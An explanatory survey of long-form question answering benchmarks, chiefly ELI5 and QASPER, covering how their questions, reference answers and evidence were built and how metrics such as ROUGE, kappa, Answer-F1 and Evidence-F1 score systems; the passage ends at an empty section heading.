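# Long-form question answering benchmarks and how they have been evaluated

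## What a long-form question answering benchmark consists of

Long-form question answering (LFQA) is the task of answering a question with an explanation of several sentences or paragraphs. It grew out of an older kind of question answering in which the right answer is a name, a date or a short phrase. An LFQA benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, so that researchers can compare systems. The first large one, *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019), takes its questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

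One of those questions is how jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems. A system that could only copy a phrase from a document could not answer it well. The web text supplied with the question includes the phrases "primitive nerve cells" and "nerve rings", which name parts of the animal but don't explain how it uses them to sense its surroundings and respond. A good answer also has to correct the question, because jellyfish do have a simple nervous system. The answer in the dataset, written by a Reddit user, is 327 words long.

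That is long even for ELI5, where the average answer has about 131 words. The average is 3.2 words in SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages, and 2.0 in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A program can check a two-word answer by looking for an exact match, but that doesn't work for a 131-word explanation, because two people who understand jellyfish equally well will write different ones.

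### The parts of a benchmark

The jellyfish example has three of the usual parts of a benchmark: a question, a reference answer and evidence. Benchmark makers also split the questions into training and held-out sets and add a scoring rule.

A reference answer, which some papers call the gold answer, is an answer, usually written by a human, that is compared with a system's answer. It is one of several good ways to answer the question. The jellyfish answer mentions that most jellyfish have short lives and that they are over 95% water, but leaving out both facts would not make an answer worse. People no longer write all reference answers. In *LF-VideoQA* (2026), a benchmark on long videos, a language model writes a reference answer of 60 to 140 words, and a later step removes whatever the screenplay does not support.

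Evidence means the passages, tables or figures that support an answer. For the jellyfish question, it is about 1,070 words of web text. Some benchmarks provide the evidence, while others require the system to search a collection for relevant documents, which is called retrieval. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (Srivastava and Memon, 2024) describes the common design, in which a "retriever" fetches documents and a "reader" produces an answer from them. Either component can fail while the other works, so it makes sense to score them separately. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) explains that the KILT benchmark, which includes a version of ELI5, has one score for finding the Wikipedia articles that human annotators marked as relevant and another for the answer itself.

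A reader can be extractive, copying its answer from the source text, or abstractive, writing the answer in new words. Fan and colleagues tried both on the jellyfish question. Their extractive model returned sensible sentences about nerve nets, but its answer opened with "But none of these hypotheses make much sense for a jellyfish", without having introduced any hypotheses. Their best abstractive model addressed the question from the first sentence, but then wrote that jellyfish "don't even know what to do with their bodies". When the researchers themselves checked a sample of answers against the evidence, they found 40% of the extractive answers accurate and only 19% of the abstractive answers fully accurate. The abstractive answers were more often relevant (84% against 68%). Today's language models write far better than either system, but this trade-off between accuracy and relevance explains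 why early work took copying seriously as a way to answer long-form questions.

Fan and colleagues split ELI5 into about 237,000 questions for training, 10,000 for validation and 25,000 for testing. Developers use the validation questions to choose between versions of a system, and the test questions to measure the final one. Both sets should be held out, or kept out of the training data, because a system trained on them could score well by repeating memorized answers. This is hard to guarantee for large language models, whose training data includes much of the public web and may well contain the test questions and their answers, a problem known as contamination. To avoid it, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, collected Reddit questions from the second half of 2021, because the model they wanted to examine had training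 data only up to June of that year.

Benchmarks differ most in their scoring rules. Scores can come from counting words, from people choosing the answer they prefer, or from checking an answer against a list of points. These lists have become quite detailed. GAMUT, the benchmark in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026), averages 15.2 yes-or-no checks per question, nearly all with a supporting web source. *LF-VideoQA* divides its points into core claims, which a complete answer must make, and context claims, which an answer may omit but must not contradict.

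### Counting shared words

The oldest of these rules, and for years the standard one, is ROUGE, a family of scores first devised for summaries. Each score measures how much wording a system's answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L measures the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

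Call the length of that subsequence L, the number of words in the system's answer m, and the number in the reference answer n. Precision is the share of the system's answer that lies in the subsequence, and recall is the share of the reference answer that does:

P = L / m and R = L / n

The usual ROUGE-L score is the F1, or harmonic mean, of the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2L / (m + n)

ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are calculated the same way, but with L replaced by the number of shared words or word pairs, and m and n by the total number of words or pairs. ROUGE originally emphasized recall alone, as its full name (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) suggests, but Fan and colleagues report F1 for all three versions. Unlike with recall, a system cannot raise its F1 score just by writing more until it has used every word in the reference.

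Suppose the question is why the sea has tides, and the reference answer is "the moon pulls the sea towards it", which has seven words. One system wrongly answers "the moon pulls the sea away from it". Six of its eight words (the, moon, pulls, the, sea, it) appear in the reference in the same order, so precision is 6/8, recall is 6/7, and ROUGE-L is 12/15, or 0.80. A second system gives an acceptable answer, "gravity from our satellite raises the water". This also has seven words but shares only "the" with the reference, so precision, recall and ROUGE-L are all 1/7, or about 0.14.

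A third answer, "It pulls the sea towards the moon", shows how the versions of ROUGE differ, because it uses the same seven words as the reference in a different order.

| System's answer | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the moon pulls the sea away from it | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| gravity from our satellite raises the water | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| it pulls the sea towards the moon | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

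ROUGE-1 does not account for word order, so the third answer gets a perfect score. The other two versions do account for order, but none of the three measures meaning, and "towards" and "away from" are treated only as different strings of letters. These sentences are contrived. In a hundred-word answer, reversing a single preposition would hardly change the score, which is also a problem.

The choice of reference answer matters more for some questions than for others. Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) measured the ROUGE-L between two human answers to the same question in ELI5 and in their own dataset, ASQA. It averaged 16.9 out of 100 in ELI5, so one person's answer would score poorly against another's, and 49.6 in ASQA. The researchers acknowledge that the overlap in ASQA may be inflated because their annotators worked from common guidelines and the same list of facts to include, whereas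 ELI5's answers come from Reddit users, who write as they please. Still, a reference answer is a much better guide to what another person would write in ASQA than in ELI5.

### Comparing answers in pairs

The main alternative to counting words is to ask a judge. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees one question and two answers, ideally in random order, and picks the better answer. Some studies, including one by Krishna and colleagues, also allow ties. The judge doesn't have to decide whether an answer deserves a 3 or a 4 out of 5, and no reference answer is needed, though one can be included as a candidate. The comparisons produce only a ranking. If system A wins 70% of its comparisons with system B, A is probably better, but both could be bad.

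The result is also only as good as the judges, and one way to check them is to see whether they agree. The plain percentage of agreement flatters them, because two people who toss coins will pick the same answer half the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give an example in which two obstetricians sort 20 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal and abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%. One labels 30% of the recordings abnormal and the other 45%, so if they had labeled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on about 52% (0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55). Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

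Agreement on long answers can be much lower than that. Xu and colleagues hired specialists to compare answers in their own fields and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version that allows more than two judges. It ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. If chance agreement is one half, a kappa of 0.40 means that two economists picked the same answer about 70% of the time.

Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly all the items fall into one class. Suppose two judges each say "yes" to 90% of items and agree on 85% of them. By the method above, chance agreement is 82%, and kappa is only 0.17. Gwet's AC1 is based on the assumption that judges guess only on the hard items. Its formula for chance agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "yes" labels. This gives 18% here, and an AC1 of 0.82. The choice of coefficient can therefore change whether the same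 judgments look reliable. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* (Westover, Westover and Westover, 2024) shows that AC1's formula overstates chance agreement when the level of agreement is middling, which makes the coefficient too low.

### What counts as a long-form question

Researchers do not agree on how to define long-form question answering (LFQA). In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) compare six earlier definitions and find them inconsistent. One difference is whether the task requires retrieval. Krishna and colleagues write that LFQA "involves retrieving documents relevant to a given question" and then writing a paragraph from them, while *LFQA-E* (2024) allows answers based on either documents or the model's own knowledge.

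The questions also differ. Stelmakh and colleagues describe long-form questions as ones that require in-depth explanations, but the questions in ASQA are ambiguous factual ones, such as who ruled France in 1830. That question needs a paragraph because it has two answers, Charles X until the July Revolution and Louis-Philippe after it, and the response has to explain how one followed the other. Srivastava and Memon put ASQA in a separate category for ambiguous questions and count ELI5 as the only long-form dataset for systems that answer questions on any topic.

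Jahan and colleagues defined long-form questions in order to filter a large pool of online prompts for a dataset of human preferences between answers. Under their definition, a question must express "a single, well-defined information need" that calls for a detailed answer of several sentences, with explanation, reasoning or a description of a process. The definition excludes requests for personal advice, opinions or recommendations, and questions that bundle loosely related sub-questions. It also excludes anything that a single fact, a yes or no, a piece of code, a calculation or a poem would satisfy. For example, "How is pure mathematics researched?" qualifies, but a request for a good documentary about evolution does not. The question of whether chameleons change colour mainly to blend in also qualifies, despite its yes-or-no form, because a proper answer has to explain the biology.

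Five students tested the definition by labelling questions as long-form or not. On the first 100 questions, with an early version of the wording, their agreement (AC1) was 0.65. Jahan and colleagues then revised the wording using the students' feedback and ran another round with longer questions from a different source. AC1 fell to 0.55, which they call moderate agreement and take as a sign of consistency on difficult cases. Because the questions also changed, the fall does not show whether the revision helped or hurt. Both figures do show that people who have just read a careful definition of a long-form question still disagree fairly often about which questions fit it.

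The same labels served as a test for language models. When GPT-4o sorted the second batch, the revised wording raised its precision from 0.71 to 0.95, while its recall fell from 0.65 to 0.63. Nearly all the questions it accepted were long-form by the students' majority vote, but it rejected more than a third of the questions the students would have kept. That loss is tolerable when there are hundreds of thousands of prompts to choose from. Llama-4, a cheaper model, accepted as long-form 96% of the 20,048 ELI5 questions on which it was fully confident.

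Other familiar datasets are harder to count as long-form. Jahan and colleagues list NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and films, and QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, among the resources for LFQA. But QASPER's answers are often short, and NarrativeQA's average 4.7 words by Fan and colleagues' count.

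## ELI5 and its questions from Reddit

The answers in ELI5 are long because people wrote them to explain things to other people, not to build a dataset. Fan and colleagues chose the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum over sites such as Yahoo Answers and Quora because its answers should be self-contained and in simple language. Such answers require little knowledge of the world, so a model can learn from them more easily.

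### From threads to reference answers

Fan and colleagues took threads posted up to July 2018 and kept a question only if it had a score of at least 2 and at least one answer that also scored 2 or more. They wanted only to ensure that someone other than the author had read the thread and found it appropriate. According to the documentation of the *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*, a later collection of Reddit answers on Hugging Face, a Reddit score is one plus the upvotes minus the downvotes, so a score of 2 can mean a single upvote.

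About 272,000 questions passed the filter. The highest-scoring answer to each became its reference answer. In 63% of the threads, at least one other answer also scored high enough to qualify, but the researchers used only the reference answer in their experiments.

The choice of reference answer can rest on very few votes. One test question, which Hugging Face shows as an example, is why water at room temperature feels colder than the air around it. The reference is the top answer, which has a score of 5 and explains in three sentences that water draws heat from the skin faster than air does. The runner-up, with a score of 2, is also a good answer. It is longer, and makes the same point by comparing a steel bench with a wooden one before discussing wind and evaporation.

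The questions are long too, at 42 words on average, because users often follow the title with a paragraph explaining what puzzles them. "Why" questions make up 45% of the dataset and "how" questions 27%, compared with 1.4% and 8.9% in SQuAD. Even the "what" questions tend to need a paragraph-long answer, since many of them ask for the difference between two things.

### Evidence from the web

In early experiments, Wikipedia covered too few of the topics, so Fan and colleagues used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They indexed the English pages from July 2018 and retrieved the 100 most relevant ones for each question, leaving out Reddit. These pages contained about 212,000 words per question, far more than the models of 2019 could process.

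To shorten it, they split the pages into sentences and ranked these by TF-IDF similarity to the question. TF-IDF gives each word in a text a weight, which in its common form is

weight = (times the word occurs in the text) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of texts in the collection and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose there are 1,000 sentences, and "the" occurs in all of them, "without" in 100 and "jellyfish" in 10. With logarithms to base 10, one occurrence of each gets a weight of 0, 1 and 2. Two texts are similar if they share words with high weights. A sentence that explains nerve nets without using any word from the question gets no credit at all.

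The researchers kept the 15 best sentences, added the sentence before and after each, and joined them into one "support document". These documents average 858 words, about 0.4% of the text on the 100 pages.

They tested the effect of this cut with an oracle, a program that looks at the reference answer and picks up to ten sentences that share as many words with it as possible. The oracle reached a ROUGE-1 of 27.4 (out of 100) when it picked from the support document and 54.8 when it picked from all 100 pages. For 1,000 questions, they also ran it on the 500 top-ranked passages, and fewer than 9% of the sentences it picked came from the first 20. Some of the gain in ROUGE-1 must be luck, because a program that searches 200 times as much text will find more matching words whether or not the passages explain anything. Still, the ranking clearly discards a lot of text that resembles the answer.

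The researchers also used TF-IDF to measure the similarity of every pair of questions, and drew the validation and test sets from questions with no close neighbour. But TF-IDF does not detect a repeated question that is worded differently, which later turned out to be a serious flaw.

### How good the reference answers are

Fan and colleagues read 500 random training examples, checking each reference answer and support document against the question. They judged that 94.5% of the answers fully addressed the question and that 90.2% also explained the answer. The support document contained the full answer for 65% of the questions and relevant information for 92%. A system that relied only on these documents therefore could not fully answer about a third of the questions.

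Some ELI5 answers fail to give a useful explanation. The top answer to a question about flying a spaceship through Jupiter recommends a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. Someone whose vision sometimes turns white for a moment is told "Time to see a doctor". An answer about whether people can sue a rescuer who breaks their ribs ends with "Sorry, this response has become useless".

Xu, Li and Choi (2022), in *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, asked crowdworkers to check 1,035 ELI5 answers of 3 to 15 sentences, with at least three people on each, and found 19% of the question-answer pairs invalid. Their definition of invalid included questions that are really several questions (4%) and answers that reject an assumption in the question (10%), although rejecting an assumption is part of what makes the jellyfish answer good. The figure comparable to Fan and colleagues' 5.5% is the 10% of pairs with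 no valid answer. Together, the two studies suggest that between 5% and 10% of reference answers don't answer the question.

### The original metrics

Fan and colleagues reported ROUGE for complete answers, along with three measures that apply only to models that write word by word. The first is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts each word of the reference answer from the words before it:

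perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word i | all earlier words))

Here N is the number of words and p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. A perplexity of 33 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely words, so lower is better. FILL-1 is the share of nouns, verbs and adjectives that a model predicts correctly from the text before them. For ROUGE-20%, the model receives the question, the support document and the first 80% of the reference answer, and writes the rest. ROUGE then measures the overlap between this ending and the real one. The idea is that there are fewer ways to finish a nearly complete answer than to write one from scratch.

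Crowdworkers rated fluency on a five-point scale, judged whether each answer was correct, and chose between answers from two systems based on both readability and accuracy. Three people made each judgment. The paper reports that at least two of the three almost always agreed on whether an answer's fluency was good, neutral or bad. This is weak evidence of reliability, because if three people chose at random among three options, at least two would match 78% of the time. All three agreed in about 60% of cases for most systems, well above the 11% expected by chance.

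The crowdworkers who judged accuracy did not see the support documents. The researchers therefore judged 100 answers themselves with the documents at hand.

### Results for the first systems

The extractive system was BiDAF, a model for finding short answers in a passage, which Fan and colleagues retrained to return the five sentences it scored highest. One kind of abstractive system was a language model, which continued a text made up of the question, the document and the start of the answer. The other was a sequence-to-sequence (Seq2Seq) model, which read the question and document before writing the answer.

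An ordinary Seq2Seq model is trained only to predict the words of the answer. The researchers' best system, the multi-task model, was also trained on other tasks using the same data, such as producing the document from the question and restoring hidden words.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole support document | 16.8 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answer to the most similar training question | 16.7 | 2.3 | 12.5 |
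| Extractive model (BidAF) | 23.5 | 3.1 | 17.5 |
| Oracle choosing from the support document | 27.4 | 2.8 | 19.9 |
| Language model with document | 26.4 | 4.0 | 20.5 |
| Seq2Seq without document | 28.3 | 5.1 | 22.7 |
| Seq2Seq with document | 28.3 | 5.1 | 22.8 |
| Multi-task Seq2Seq | 28.9 | 5.4 | 23.1 |

Oddly, the Seq2Seq model did no better with the evidence than without it, and the language model did worse with it (26.4 against 27.8 on ROUGE-1). A good score is therefore almost no evidence that a model used its documents. The multi-task model also beat the oracle, which is odd because the oracle had seen the reference answer. Fan and colleagues suggest that abstractive models score higher because they can adapt to the difference between ordinary web pages and Reddit. A model that writes like a Reddit user will share words with Reddit users' answers, whatever the question.

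The multi-task model scored 5.4 points higher than the extractive one on ROUGE-1, but its answers were judged fully accurate less than half as often (19% against 40%). The crowdworkers, who judged without seeing documents, also found the extractive answers slightly more accurate. In direct comparisons, however, they preferred the multi-task model 57% of the time, presumably because its answers more often stuck to the question.

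A bad answer can get a high ROUGE score. Asked why television shows hide logos, the multi-task model wrote that "you're paying to have the show shown for free". The reference answer explains that companies such as Apple have to pay for product placement. Fan and colleagues note that the model's answer still scored high on ROUGE. It often mentions shows and paying, as does any answer to this question.

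The researchers acknowledged this problem, writing that full-answer ROUGE separates models of the same general design reasonably well but "cannot rate an abstractive system against an extractive one". Yet their abstract cites "automatic and human evaluations" as showing that the abstractive model outperforms the extractive one. By their own account, only the human evaluations can support that comparison, and those results are mixed.

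Perplexity and FILL-1 did worse still. The language model had a much lower perplexity than the ordinary Seq2Seq model (33.9 against 55.1) and predicted more nouns correctly than any Seq2Seq system, but its answers were very poor. Its answer about jellyfish includes the lines "They can not move. They move." Crowdworkers preferred every other system to it in at least 91% of comparisons. ROUGE-20% did rank the three abstractive systems in the same order as the crowdworkers, with ROUGE-1 scores of 26.3 for the language model, 32.7 for Seq2Seq and 37.2 for the multi-task model. That is only three systems, though, and ROUGE-20% cannot be used on an extractive system, because such a system does not continue a text.

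Crowdworkers preferred the reference answers, which Reddit users wrote, in at least 85.5% of comparisons with each system.

### What a top-voted answer can and cannot do

That preference is the best argument for using Reddit answers as references. They include hundreds of thousands of real explanations that ordinary readers found helpful. They are a reasonable baseline for pairwise comparisons, and a system can learn from them what a lay explanation sounds like.

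The top-voted answer is not necessarily the best in its thread, however. Early comments tend to get higher scores because more people see them, and because scores are public, a high score attracts more votes. SHP's creators, who say that ELI5's scores alone are not enough to infer preferences, therefore count one answer as preferred to another only if it was posted later and still scored higher. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found the same pattern in online peer support for mental health. Comments from the first 30 minutes were worse than those from the next 30 on all eight measures of quality, but earlier comments tended to get more upvotes. People looking for emotional support may vote differently from ELI5 readers, but the advantage of being early should apply to both.

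Votes also don't show that an answer is true. SHP's creators warn that the preferred answer "is not necessarily the more factual one" and that most comments cite no sources. Yacine Jernite, one of ELI5's creators, helped write the dataset's documentation in McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021), *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*. The documentation describes the answers as the opinions of Reddit users, which "should not be considered to represent a ground truth", and says they are likely to lean towards Western perspectives, especially on history.

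A third difficulty is that much of the text in ELI5 answers doesn't answer the question. Xu, Li and Choi had linguistics students label the role of 2,670 sentences from these answers. Only 58% answered the question directly. Another 18% gave background information, 13% gave examples, and 10% did something else, such as complaining about the other replies or crediting the person who installed the writer's heat pump. ROUGE gives equal credit for matching the words in any of these sentences. Models also learn to write such sentences. The multi-task model, for example, ended an explanation of stomach noises by claiming to be a gastroenterologist.

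Finally, the users wrote their answers without seeing the evidence. Xu, Li and Choi measured what share of the content words in each answer sentence also appear in Wikipedia passages that other researchers later paired with the question. The average was 9%, compared with 64% for WebGPT, an OpenAI project in which trained annotators searched the web and wrote new answers to ELI5 questions from what they found. A system that keeps closely to its documents will therefore tend to write answers unlike the ELI5 reference answers, even if everything it writes is correct.

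### Whether the dataset is still available

The original version of ELI5 is no longer available from its official sources. Its creators published code for rebuilding the dataset from Reddit text held by Pushshift, an independent archive of the site. In April 2023 Reddit announced new restrictions on automated access to its data. Archive Team, a volunteer group that preserves websites, records that Reddit cut off Pushshift on May 1 and that the older archives became inaccessible a week later. Hugging Face now labels its official copy "defunct and no longer accessible".

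A determined researcher could still rebuild most of ELI5. Archive Team lists a torrent of Reddit posts and comments from June 2005 to December 2022, which covers the whole period of the dataset, and Fan and colleagues released the Common Crawl identifiers of the 100 pages for each question. But the old download scripts won't work. In May 2026 the research group CDSC deleted its Pushshift scripts from *Utilities for Reddit Data Science* because they no longer worked, and now directs users to torrents and to Arctic Shift, another Reddit archive. McMillan-Major and colleagues also state that the dataset's license depends on the unclear legal status of Pushshift's data.

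Most people use one of the partial copies instead. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ELI5* describes one with 325,475 question-answer pairs. It lacks support documents and vote scores, and it has only a training set, so users cannot tell which questions were meant for testing. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ELI5-Category* describes a smaller, newer dataset that three students at Georgetown University made from posts from 2017 to 2021. To keep repeated questions out of the test set, they split about 105,000 questions by topic. The test questions are all about engineering and the main validation questions are all about culture, so a test score is little evidence of how well a model answers questions about biology, the largest topic in the training set.

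Even the official copy of ELI5 differed from the dataset described in the paper. It had 272,634 training questions from the ELI5 forum, compared with 237,000 in the paper. It also included questions up to August 2019 and added questions from two other forums, on science and history. So two papers that report results "on ELI5" may have used different questions.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

One recent use is to train language models on questions that have no single right answer. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, took 10,444 ELI5 questions for training and 1,056 for testing, and mixed them with two other datasets. They used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes several answers to a question, here four, and each receives a reward r. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according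 to its advantage over the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If the rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The model learns to write more like the last answer and less like the first.

Everything depends on where the rewards come from, and Li and colleagues compared four sources. Two were existing measures of similarity to the reference answer: ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning in context. Another was PrefBERT, a small model they had trained on human-style quality ratings to score an answer against a reference. The last was a larger reward model that does not use a reference. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model simply learns to reproduce the reference answers. GPT-4 then rated answers to the test questions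 from 1 to 5. These are the ELI5 results for a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Training | Average rating | Answers rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.90 | 66% |
| Larger reward model | 4.29 | 92% |
| PrefBERT | 4.09 | 85% |
| BERTScore | 3.79 | 61% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.66 | 51% |
| Fine-tuning on reference answers | 2.19 | 3% |

Rewarding overlap with Reddit answers made the model worse than it was without further training, and fine-tuning it to reproduce them made it much worse. Fine-tuning did much less damage on Alpaca, another of the datasets, where an OpenAI model had written the references and the score fell from 3.75 to 3.32. Some of the difference may reflect the judge's preferences. GPT-4 rated organization and completeness as well as factuality, and Li and colleagues warn that such judges favour long answers, which probably inflates the results for the larger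 reward model. PrefBERT also relies on the references, and the model trained with it did improve, so they seem to work as a rough guide to what a good answer covers, but badly as text to imitate.

ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations, also includes ELI5 questions, and both *FineRef* (2026) and *C²-Cite* (2026) used it. It measures how many of the claims in the reference answer also appear in the system's answer. *FineRef* reports a score of only 14.2 out of 100 for GPT-4, probably in part because the Reddit users didn't base their answers on the retrieved documents. *CAGE* (2026), which also tests citations, counts 207 of 1,000 ELI5 questions as answerable from the retrieved documents.

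Other papers use ELI5 mainly for its questions. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) used them as prompts for testing watermarks, hidden patterns that identify machine-written text. *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (2026) used them to study when a system can reuse a stored answer to a similar question, and *Classroom AI* (2026) took 12,000 questions from ELI5-Category to test models that explain things at a given school grade. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) also used the Reddit answers, but only as samples of human writing. It paired them with answers by the language model Mistral-7B to 15,000 of the questions, to test whether detectors could tell the two apart.

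## QASPER and its questions from titles and abstracts

*A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers* (Dasigi, Lo and colleagues, 2021) presents QASPER, a dataset of 5,049 questions on 1,585 papers about natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The people who answered the questions had the paper in front of them and marked the passages they relied on, whereas in ELI5, researchers looked for evidence only after Reddit users had written the answers.

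### Writing the questions and the answers

Twenty-five people wrote the questions and a separate group of 51 answered them. All were graduate students or freelancers who regularly read NLP papers. The question writers could search for papers on subjects that interested them, but they saw only the title and abstract. They asked questions that the abstract left open and the rest of the paper would probably answer. The researchers paid by the hour, about $25 on average, so nobody earned more by writing questions faster.

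Hiding the paper was meant to get questions from people who didn't know the answer. Dasigi and colleagues contrast this with datasets such as SQuAD, whose question writers already knew the answer and asked only to test the reader. But someone who has read only an abstract can't ask about a surprising detail in the method, and QASA, a later dataset paper, criticizes questions written from abstracts as shallow.

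Typical questions are "How is the text segmented?" and "What hand-crafted features are used?" The researchers sorted a sample of 200 questions and found that two thirds made sense only for the paper they were asked about. The remaining third, such as "What datasets do they use?", would suit almost any paper in the field. These general questions later caused trouble for researchers who wanted to search many papers at once.

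The people who answered the questions had to pass a qualification exam. For each question, they decided whether the paper answered it. If it did, they selected the smallest set of paragraphs, tables or figures that contained the answer, then wrote a concise answer or copied one from the text. If several paragraphs were equally good, Dasigi and colleagues asked them to choose the earliest.

### Short answers from long documents

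McDonald, Tsan and colleagues (2022), in *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend*, count 7,993 answers, because many questions have more than one. Of these, 51.8% are extractive, 24.2% are abstractive, 13.9% are yes or no, and 10.2% indicate that the paper does not answer the question.

Most QASPER answers are short. The extractive ones average 14.4 words and the abstractive ones 15.6, roughly a ninth the length of an average ELI5 answer. About a quarter of all answers are just "yes", "no" or "unanswerable". Many of the questions also wouldn't meet Jahan and colleagues' definition of a long-form question, because a single fact would answer them.

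Researchers still group QASPER with long-form datasets because a system has to read a whole paper, produce free text instead of choosing from options, and often combine passages that lie far apart. For example, answering one question about a paper's "baselines" (the simple methods it compares itself with) requires learning from one section that the documents come already ranked, and from another that the baselines pick from that ranking.

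Dasigi and colleagues report that 55.5% of the answers based only on text cite more than one paragraph. In *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026) found a lower share, 43% of the 4,303 questions whose evidence they could use. Although the first team counted answers and the second counted questions, both figures suggest that a single paragraph is enough for roughly half of QASPER. About 13% of the questions need a table or figure.

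### How reliable the reference answers are

Annotators agreed 90% of the time on whether a question was answerable, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because so few answers are "unanswerable". If each annotator gave that label to 10% of the questions, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.44.

The researchers also checked 273 answers to 100 questions that had several answers each, and judged 75.8% of the answers correct. For 98% of the questions, at least one answer was correct. They therefore made sure that 98% of the test questions and 74% of the validation questions had more than one reference answer.

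Only 44% of all questions have more than one answer, and nearly all of those are in the test and validation sets, so almost no training questions have a second answer. If the same error rate holds in the training set, about a quarter of its 2,593 questions have a wrong answer and no correct one.

### Answer-F1 and Evidence-F1

Answer-F1 comes from SQuAD. Like ROUGE-1, it is the F1 score for the words that two answers share, regardless of order, but it first converts both answers to lower case and removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", as *GLASS* (2025) describes.

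When a question has several reference answers, the program calculates F1 against each and keeps the highest. A system's score is the average over all questions.

One of the test questions asks for a paper's performance metrics, and the reference answer is "Rouge-1, Rouge-2 and Rouge-4 recall". The system answered "Rouge scores". Without hyphens, the reference becomes the words "rouge1", "rouge2", "and", "rouge4" and "recall", while the system's answer is "rouge" and "scores". They share no words, so the score is 0, even though the system's answer is true but incomplete. The other two answers in this table are invented for comparison.

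| System's answer | Words shared | Answer-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rouge scores | 0 of 2 | 0.00 |
| Rouge-1, Rouge-2 and Rouge-4 precision | 4 of 5 | 0.80 |
| Rouge-1 and Rouge-2 recall | 4 of 4 | 0.89 |

The middle answer is wrong, since it mixes up precision and recall, but it still scores 0.80, far higher than the vague answer.

Taking the maximum over references reduces this problem. If a second annotator had written just "ROUGE", "Rouge scores" would share one word with that reference and score 0.67. A correct answer also seldom loses credit because one reference is wrong. But a system that repeats an annotator's mistake also gets full credit.

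Evidence-F1 applies the same formula to paragraphs, tables and figures. Suppose an annotator marked three paragraphs and a system chose two, one of which was among the three. Precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3, and Evidence-F1 is 0.40. The program again takes the highest score over annotators. Because annotators marked the earliest adequate paragraph, a system that instead chooses a paragraph in the conclusion that repeats the same fact may score zero.

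### The first results

In 2021 most language models could read only 512 or 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Dasigi and colleagues used the Longformer-Encoder-Decoder (LED), which could take in 16,000, enough for 99% of the papers. They trained it on QASPER with different amounts of each paper as input, and left out questions that needed a table or figure. These are the Answer-F1 scores on the test set, multiplied by 100:

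| Input | Extractive | Abstractive | Yes/no | Unanswerable | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 5.9 | 7.4 | 66.4 | 66.7 | 22.5 |
| Question and introduction | 6.6 | 3.2 | 67.3 | 78.1 | 24.1 |
| Question and full text | 31.0 | 15.8 | 70.3 | 26.2 | 32.8 |
| Full text, also trained to pick evidence | 30.0 | 15.0 | 68.9 | 45.0 | 33.6 |
| Humans | 58.9 | 39.7 | 79.0 | 69.4 | 60.9 |

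A model given only the question scored 22.5, two thirds of the best score. When each question type is weighted by its share of the dataset, yes/no and unanswerable questions account for about three quarters of that 22.5. Yes/no questions are easy to recognize from their wording, and the model guessed the answer correctly about two times in three. For many other questions it answered "unanswerable", which is sometimes the reference answer.

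Giving the model the full paper helped mainly on extractive questions, where its score rose from 5.9 to about 30. It barely helped on yes/no questions and made the model much worse at identifying unanswerable ones. The overall score doesn't show these differences, so QASPER results mean little unless they are broken down by answer type.

Dasigi and colleagues attribute a 0.8-point improvement to training on evidence. But on the validation set, the same training lowered the score from 29.1 to 28.0, so it is doubtful whether it helped.

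#### The human score

To estimate human performance, the researchers took test questions with at least three answers, treated each answer in turn as if a system had written it, and scored it against the others. The average score was 60.9. They call this a lower bound because a person's answer usually had only two references to match, whereas a system's had three, and because the annotators were practitioners rather than experts on each paper's subject, who would probably have done better.

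The human score for abstractive answers, only 39.7, is another reason not to treat 60.9 as a ceiling. NLP practitioners wrote the answers, so the low score more likely comes from differences in wording, which lower Answer-F1, than from misunderstood questions.

#### Finding the evidence

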